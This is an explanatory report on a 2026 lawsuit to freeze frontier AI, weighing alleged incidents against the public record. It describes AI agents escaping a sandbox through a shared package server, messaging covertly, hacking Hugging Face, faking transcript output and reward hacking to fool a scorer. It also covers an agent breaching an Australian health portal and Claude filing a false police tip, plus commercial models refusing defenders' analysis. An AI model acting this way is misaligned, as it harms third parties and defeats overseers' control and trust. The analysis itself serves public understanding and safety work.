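# Loss-of-Control, Bioweapon and Cyberattack Allegations in the November 2026 Lawsuit to Freeze Frontier AI

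## The lawsuit and the evidence it puts forward

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups sued five of the world's leading AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. They want a judge to bar the companies from building AI models more capable than their current ones. They argue that the companies' systems already break into other people's computers without anyone telling them to, and that the companies do not fully understand these systems and have no reliable way to control them. They also say that the people who run the companies have warned publicly for years that more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

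Some of the allegations are much easier to check than others. A break-in leaves records, but anyone arguing about whether a catastrophe will happen has to rely on trends, tests and judgement.

### The parties and the order they want

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, the trading name of Future Tech Insights Inc. Ali Swenson of the Associated Press describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026). Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

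The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The five companies count as seven legal entities because the plaintiffs sued both OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, and both SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. The plaintiffs call the defendants the "Frontier AI Companies". A frontier model is one that is among the most capable when its developer builds it, so this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary ones.

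What the plaintiffs want is an injunction, a court order that requires a party to do something or to stop doing it. News outlets describe the order in different ways. Swenson writes that it would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), has it barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The most exact account is EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), which separates two requests:

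- The companies may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the date of the complaint.
- They may not use AI systems to conduct or direct, autonomously, research and development aimed at more capable systems.

The EconoTimes version, which would cap how capable models can be, is narrower than the headlines. The companies could keep selling their existing models and, on a plain reading, release new ones that were cheaper or faster but no more capable. Much would depend on how capability is measured and whether the cap counts models that a company has built but not released. If the cap applies to each company separately, it would also keep the weaker developers behind the stronger ones. The ban on autonomous AI research presumably matters most if a judge refuses the cap and looks for something smaller to grant, since a company barred from building a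 more capable system has little use for AI that designs one.

### What a complaint is

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiffs' lawyers state their side's claims. The court does not check the facts before accepting it, and the defendants answer only later. An accurate complaint and a mostly wrong one can therefore look much the same when they are filed.

The lawsuit is at an early stage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November, and the copy the site's staff reviewed still had a blank space for the case number. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply. As Bot Mutiny notes, the filing establishes that the suit exists, who the parties are, which law the plaintiffs rely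 on and which statements they quote, but not that any model is unsafe or any practice unlawful.

The complaint runs to 63 pages, according to Pascal Hetzscholdt's commentary *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). Paragraphs 1 to 11 of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are the direct source for the incidents, the allegations about understanding and control, and the executives' warnings. The rest comes from secondary sources: Bot Mutiny for the list of unlawful practices, EconoTimes for the order, the two wire services for a few quotations from later in the complaint, and Hetzscholdt for the complaint's overall structure.

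The plaintiffs rely heavily on secondary sources, citing news stories from the New York Times, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters for four of the incidents in paragraph 1. This is acceptable, but it puts at least one reporter between the allegation and the event. The better evidence is what the developers disclosed, what the affected organisations found on their own systems, and what outside investigators concluded from both.

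### The five practices

The plaintiffs sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute that bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms the health, safety or property use of a whole community. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. Recursive self-improvement of AI systems.
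2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack third-party computer systems.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes it as a stage at which AI could essentially design and train its next generation with little human involvement. The plaintiffs fear a runaway process in which AI becomes far more powerful than people and impossible for them to control or understand. They define artificial general intelligence in a fairly standard way, as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level.

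Each item on the list calls for a different sort of proof. "Systems that hack" is a claim about events, and one well-documented break-in would largely prove it, at least against the company whose model did it. "Systems that can escape" is a claim about an ability, which a single real escape would prove, but so might a convincing laboratory test. "Systems that pose catastrophic risks" is a claim about probability, and no single event settles it. In the items on recursive self-improvement and general intelligence, the plaintiffs object to what the companies are trying to build. The companies' stated plans may be enough to show that they are trying, but showing that the attempt is dangerous requires a forecast.

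### How the factual case fits together

The plaintiffs begin with past events, most of which involve AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. If asked about a website's weaknesses, for example, an agent with the right tools can try to exploit them as well as describe them. Developers usually run risky trials of agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems.

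Paragraph 1 opens with the failure of such an environment. In July 2026, the plaintiffs allege, hundreds of agents at OpenAI escaped, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform, which Hetzscholdt identifies as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Four shorter allegations follow:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database;
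- a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- the bypassing of a paywall around vote count data from the State of Georgia.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs add that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous cyberattacks and similar events.

Companies were investigating the thousands of events cited in paragraph 1, so the figure is not a count of confirmed break-ins. The plaintiffs also call the four shorter items "attacks", although by their own account one was an attempt, and a false tip to the police is not a cyberattack in the usual sense. The headlines in the footnotes connect OpenAI's models with the university and the Australian database, and Anthropic's with Philadelphia and Georgia. None of the incidents named in paragraph 1 involves Google, Meta or SpaceX. Since the order would bind all five companies, the plaintiffs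 need either incidents for the other three or a good argument that every frontier model shares the same defect.

The plaintiffs argue that frontier systems share a defect because they are all "black boxes". Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but an AI model acquires its abilities through training on enormous amounts of data, and its developers cannot trace every output to a cause. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies therefore cannot protect the public. They also allege that the systems do not consistently act as the companies intend, that the companies know this, and that no reliable method of control exists. Behaviour that departs from the developer's intent is called misaligned, a term that does not cover ordinary software faults or misuse by a person.

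Hetzscholdt, who is broadly sympathetic to the suit, thinks the plaintiffs are too quick to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to exercise meaningful control. He points out that nobody can predict aircraft, medicines or financial markets with complete certainty either, and that societies permit them because people can assess, monitor and limit the risks. This seems right, but it helps the companies less than it might appear to. A drug maker that cannot explain exactly how a medicine works still has to show, in trials that a regulator reviews, that it is safe enough to sell. So it matters whether the record contains similar evidence that the companies' safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) hold up when a model or a user tries to get around them.

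Misuse by people is a separate danger from loss of control, and a developer could fix either problem and still have the other. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve cyberattacks. An agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to touch is acting outside its developer's control, whereas a model that writes malicious code for a criminal may be doing exactly what he asks.

The relevant measure of misuse risk is uplift, the ability AI gives a person beyond what they would have with other tools, such as a search engine. Uplift is close to zero when a model explains a laboratory step that a textbook explains just as well, even if the transcript looks alarming, but it may be large when the model guides a novice through a step at which novices normally fail. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

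The lawsuit's opening paragraphs describe no incident involving biological weapons. They present the risk through the companies' own statements, as something the technology could enable. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) uses the present tense in its headline, referring to AI systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The plaintiffs do point to events involving cyberattacks, but the headline's claim about bioweapons goes beyond what the opening paragraphs allege.

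The plaintiffs then quote executives of four of the companies and a paper from Google's AI laboratory, in statements dating from 2014 to the week of the filing. The quotations are meant to show both that the danger is real and that the companies knew of it. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) describes the allegation as knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks. The quotations are much better evidence of knowledge than of danger. A chief executive who says that AI might end civilisation has plainly considered the possibility, but could still be wrong about the odds or could be promoting the product. The Star reports that some critics see such warnings as a calculated move to win over investors.

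### Present behaviour and future catastrophe

The plaintiffs conclude from this in paragraph 3 that today's frontier systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm", and that they are "the least capable they will ever be". Readers can test the first claim against each incident by asking what the system did, what instructions it had, what it accessed and who was harmed. The second is a prediction that capability will keep rising, which hardly anyone in the industry would dispute. But the plaintiffs also need their claim in paragraph 6 that the risks will rise along with capability.

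"Loss of control" covers any case of an AI system acting outside what its developer or user intended or permitted, from a single unauthorised act to a lasting inability to stop it. The term therefore applies both to an agent that gets around a paywall and to the permanent loss of control that, ABC News reports, the plaintiffs fear from systems as broadly capable as humans. Using one term for both makes the step between them look shorter than it is, and evidence of minor incidents does not prove that a permanent loss of control will follow.

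There is a reasonable case that the two are connected. An agent that is better at getting around obstacles will also be better at getting around its developer's restrictions, and each failure of a test environment is a small piece of evidence that developers misjudge what their systems can do. There are also reasonable grounds for doubt. Developers can patch the weaknesses that an agent exploits and monitor more closely after a failure, and a more capable model might follow its instructions more faithfully. A list of incidents cannot show which of these effects is stronger. That would require data on whether such events become more or less frequent per task as models improve, whether they become more serious, and how quickly people notice and stop them.

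The incidents alleged in paragraph 1 involve existing models, which the ceiling the plaintiffs ask for would leave in use. Even if every incident happened exactly as alleged, the most direct remedy would be tighter limits on the agents now running. A freeze on more capable models follows only if the next models are likely to be worse, or if the harm they might do is so great that even a modest probability is too much. Hetzscholdt reaches roughly the same conclusion. He finds the evidence of safety and control problems substantial, the claims about existential threats speculative, and the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult".

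## The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs open with their best-documented incident. In paragraph 1, they allege that OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. OpenAI has since admitted almost all of this, and on some points the record is worse for the company than what the plaintiffs allege.

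The platform, Hugging Face, was the first to report the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had run from start to finish. The company said it did not know which model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI released a long technical report that day with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers. METR's partner in the inquiry, Redwood Research, studies AI safety.

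Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Associated Press story on ABC News is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing the incident as ChatGPT hacking into the company. The research model's role helps the plaintiffs' case for limiting development as well as deployment, since most of the harm came from an unreleased model.

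### The task and the barrier

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the break-in worked. METR found that the instructions made it clear that the agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it got the flag any other way. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

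Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to collect those packages, and all the agents shared it, so it connected them both to the outside world and to each other.

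The agents also found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. They used these flaws to make Artifactory forward their internet requests, and they left messages for one another in its folder names.

### From the first note to the shutdown

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that needed online files it could not open. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and started replying.

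| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes through Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | An alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests |
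| 8–9 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and took over an outside company's test application | OpenAI's tests went on |
| 10–13 July | Found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and broke into the company's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and an alert reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July |
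| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | OpenAI connected the two investigations, told Hugging Face and went public |

The entry for late June is perhaps the most damaging to OpenAI. Its responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the wider network, yet the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When Artifactory failed a week later, OpenAI says, the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again.

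Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its own passwords and keys. Other agents copied the method, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours the agents went from access to one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not identify it.

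Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies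 were investigating the same incident.

### Paragraph 1 against the record

"Hundreds" is accurate and may be an understatement. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because they rely partly on AI classification of very long transcripts, but only an enormous error would bring the total below the hundreds. The agents were copies of two models working on the same kind of task, so the figure of 700 shows how far one failure spread, not how many independent failures occurred.

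"Escaped" is fair too, if it means getting past the barriers. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and one of them then bypassed OpenAI's network controls. The models kept running at OpenAI and sent their commands out through Artifactory and the outside application they had taken over. OpenAI's technical report does not describe a model copying itself onto outside computers and getting away, which the word might also suggest.

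OpenAI could therefore still switch them off once it knew what was happening, but staff began stopping the runs only about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool. The loss of control was serious but temporary, and it provides little evidence about whether a model could resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

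Both companies confirm that the agents hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. The known damage was less than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

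The plaintiffs understate the reach of the attack by mentioning only one platform. The outside application belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company that says its own platform stayed secure. In its 28 July update, OpenAI also listed four accounts on four other services that agents had accessed with credentials exposed online. In two of those accounts, the agents only read data.

OpenAI did discover the attack late. Agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, OpenAI's alert came eight days later, and connecting the alert to the intrusion took another day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the gap at a week or more and adds that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, says the FBI alerted OpenAI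 by telephone on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI's account mentions no such call and credits its own monitoring with the discovery, so the post's version remains unconfirmed. The plaintiffs could have supported their claim without it by pointing out that someone at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

The lack of human direction is the least clear-cut part. No person told an agent to attack Hugging Face, and the instructions ruled out anything beyond the specified weakness. Before anyone had identified the models, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) rightly distinguished hackers who use AI from an AI agent that runs the operation. But people had told these agents to hack something, removed the usual filters, and trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It would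 be much stranger, and more worrying for ordinary users, if an assistant broke into a company while arranging someone's calendar.

The agents took orders from one another rather than from people. One, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments to others. Another had held off running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover them. Then a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

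### Why the agents did it

A shared service with a path to the internet was plainly poor containment for tens of thousands of agents trying to hack things, and OpenAI was not watching them closely. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Better containment or monitoring might well have prevented the episode, but the lack of them does not explain why the agents tried to get out.

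In its first announcement, OpenAI explained the escape by describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

The test's design supports this explanation well, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly, never gives up and has days to work is quite likely to try something else. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, though they did not plan this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end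 up on the board.

The agents broke the literal terms of their task while trying to get a passing score, so they did not take the task too literally. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to earn the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers meant.

The agents could have gotten that score without breaking in anywhere. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within about four hours of the first message, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper online and inferred from it that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked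 so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

This looks a lot like misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI calls it that, so there is little left to argue about whether the term applies. It is harder to say how deep the problem goes.

One agent wrote in its reasoning about the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", then carried on because it might lead to a solution. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and METR found that more than 90% of them soon joined in. Many did so partly to help their peers, and some took part in experiments that could have ruined their own chance of passing. Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contain results faked this way, though the ones METR found were all small, obvious trials.

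Training seems to have encouraged the habit. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as the run continued. The more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging also became more common. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for setting the time, so it took administrator control of the machine and changed the time. The training system rewarded the agent, which would have made similar behaviour more likely later.

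Some evidence also counts against the most alarming interpretation of the agents' behavior. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. In one example, typical of the worst cases he and his colleagues found, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as manipulation. The agents did collect far more credentials and access than any single task required, but as far as anyone can tell, they did so to beat the test and not because they sought power or survival for its own sake.

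These explanations are largely complementary. Training had rewarded agents for working around limits, impossible tasks gave them a reason to do it again, and Artifactory gave them the means. OpenAI's technical report comes close to this view, but it also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline. The July attack was unusual in scale, but agents were already leaving notes and slipping onto the internet in May, during ordinary training exercises such as filling in a spreadsheet.

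METR's outside investigation team consisted of three people who spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed on seven questions with the company, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and METR noticed that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call an inquiry on such terms independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first data proved too thin.

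The criticism matters more for the account of what went wrong in training than for the basic facts of the break-in. Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the break-in from its own logs before it knew whose agents were responsible, so those facts do not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The account of the training comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with METR excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

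### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents run, and locked away the research model. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and the models derived from it. It now puts high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not let them out. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

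Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. JFrog issued a new version of Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight security flaws in the release notes that JFrog credits to OpenAI.

OpenAI also argues that its customers already had better protection than its researchers did. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software around its commercial coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. That is a big improvement if it holds up, but about 700 agents joined the July attack, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven. One agent was enough to find both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first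 way into its servers, and other agents learned of these through the message board.

Locking away the main model does not solve the problem either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust orders from other agents. This training targets the right problem, but the August reports include no results from it.

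## Incidents involving government bodies and a university

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, with the usual filters switched off. The four other cases in paragraph 1 did far less damage, but at least three of them began with work unrelated to hacking. In two of them, OpenAI's agents were looking up statistics, and in another, an Anthropic model was trying out tasks on random web pages. These cases are therefore more relevant to most users, who would want to know whether an agent doing an ordinary task will break into something or deceive someone.

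### The University of New Mexico's digital library

The plaintiffs cite a New York Times story of 23 September, which Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes at length. The Times reported that OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to hack government and university websites at least four times in May and June, without anyone telling them to. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that researches AI oversight, had identified three of the incidents, including the one in New Mexico, and OpenAI confirmed them.

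The agents' job was to collect data. When they struggled to get it from the library's website, they tried two well-known hacking techniques. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box or similar field, hoping the site will run them. The other was path traversal, in which an attacker edits a web address to reach folders the site's owner never meant to publish.

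Neither seems to have worked. Transluce found "a low number of probe payloads" (inputs that test whether a site has a particular weakness) and "no evidence of exploitation". *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) dates the attempt to 25 and 26 May and also lists it as apparently unsuccessful. The plaintiffs allege only that agents were "attempting to hack" the library, so their description of the act is accurate. However, Transluce worked largely from traces on the open web, and the university's server logs would be better evidence of whether either attempt succeeded.

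KUNM's *FRI* (2026), a bulletin from the university's public radio station, calls the university the first known public target of a rogue OpenAI hacking attempt. The university incident is the earliest of the four in the Times. On 28 May, agents tried similar techniques on Data USA, a free platform that pools American government data, again without apparent success.

The New Mexico case matters more for what it suggests about causes than for its effects. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything, and Transluce concluded that malicious activity can arise "instrumentally", as a means to a routine end such as finding a figure. That fits the more worrying explanation of the July attack, that OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles of any kind. The more reassuring explanation, that agents told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong thing, does not account for the New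 Mexico case.

Transluce's evidence also extends the timeline in both directions. Much of it comes from urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses and checks them for threats. On 6 March an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried a tool that extracts text from web pages, and when that failed too, it put a small program inside a web address. Thousands of requests using the same technique followed from mid-April. OpenAI's account of the events leading to the July attack begins on 8 May, two months after the Thai request.

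Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce found similar activity until at least 16 September, and possibly 20 September. The latest activity seemed to involve failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there. If the September agents were OpenAI's, the stricter controls the company had announced on 18 August did not fully prevent such activity.

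It is uncertain whether that condition holds. Transluce has a good match for the spring traffic. The agents sought many of the same data sources as a group that used a wiki as a message board, and both streams of activity collapsed on the same day. For September, Transluce reports only that the activity was similar. The library attempt is also less firmly tied to the July attack than some of the others. Nolan writes that Transluce could directly connect the attempts on Data USA and an Australian health agency to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but mentions no such connection for New Mexico. The dates do fit, since in May OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

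### Australia's Medicare statistics

The Australian case is the clearest break-in of the four. On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

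Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) explains that anyone, including researchers and journalists, can download health data from the portal anonymously, and that the agent was researching the cost of public healthcare. The agent was therefore allowed to visit the portal, but Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that it bypassed access controls to obtain data that the government had not published.

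OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the company's review found no evidence that the model reached the records of individual patients or clients. The Australian government also said it had no evidence of this. Hensley adds that the authorities had found no sign of a compromise in Services Australia's wider network.

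A more serious claim, that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, remains unsettled. Novaknown attributes it to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, but Nolan reports the government saying that the agent gained the ability to write to file servers, which does not establish that it did so. With that ability, the agent could have corrupted the statistics or planted a program. If it wrote any files at all, it changed a government computer. OpenAI's published account did not corroborate the claim, and in late September investigators were still examining it with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

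Much of the public anger concerned the delay. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Albanese revealed the incident on 23 September at the United Nations in New York and said he had raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that he also called the late notice unacceptable. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion and any time it then took to report it, so the total alone does not show how much of the delay was due to poor monitoring and how much to a lack of candour.

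OpenAI first said that its agents had taken unintended actions. On 29 September it apologised to Australians for the breach and for its response, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It said that the model was for internal use only and still in training, and lacked the safeguards of its public products. Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light.

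OpenAI's explanation gives its customers some reassurance, but it doesn't help the company much against a lawsuit that also targets development. Like most of the agents in the July attack, this agent ran on an unreleased model, and it worked on the open internet with fewer safeguards than a finished product. Someone at OpenAI presumably judged a research task harmless enough to allow this.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege "unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database". Every word is defensible, but many readers will picture medical records, so "health statistics database" would have been fairer. Some coverage has the same fault. Xinhua opens its story by saying that the model breached the healthcare system itself.

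The plaintiffs also leave out other Australian targets that would have helped their case. On 20 and 21 June, two days after the Medicare intrusion, agents tried to get into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Officials say the agents obtained no private information. Transluce also found attacks on the body that publishes crime statistics for New South Wales. The agents sought official statistics because government websites are where a careful researcher would look, so public bodies will suffer much of the harm when data-gathering agents misbehave.

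### The false tip in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia case involved a false tip, not a break-in. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a radio station's copy of the ABC News story that the plaintiffs cite, gives the fullest account. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for help with unsolved murders. It falsely claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time, and invited the police to contact it.

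Anthropic was running the model itself. The company said Claude was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

So Claude did not clearly break a rule by using the form, which the police had provided for the public. But it invented evidence about a murder. Few developers would think to tell a model not to do that, and a model that needs to be told should not have free access to random websites. Claude was making up example tasks, so it may have treated the form as practice. This would make the lie less sinister, but the police had no way of knowing that the witness was part of an exercise.

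The incident counts as loss of control in the broad sense, because Anthropic did not intend its model to mislead the police, but it is a mild case. Claude did not bypass any barrier, and nothing in the account suggests that it resisted correction or hid what it had done. Anthropic's own choices explain much of what went wrong. It had the model act on live pages when it could have used copies, and its instructions did not include a simple ban on submitting forms.

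Even that ban might not have been enough. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a second case at the same time, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website "instead of stopping before submission". If Anthropic had told the model to stop there, this case is better evidence of disobedience than the one the plaintiffs chose.

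The tip went to spam, never reached homicide investigators and did no known harm. Police officials did not explain why it went to spam, so the incident does not prove that the system would catch another such tip. A more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or drawn suspicion towards an innocent person. The police made the same point in their statement, stressing that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

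The department also objected to what it called an unacceptable two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It also notified the White House and published a report on 9 October. Nine days is arguably too long to take to report a false statement in a murder case, but most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

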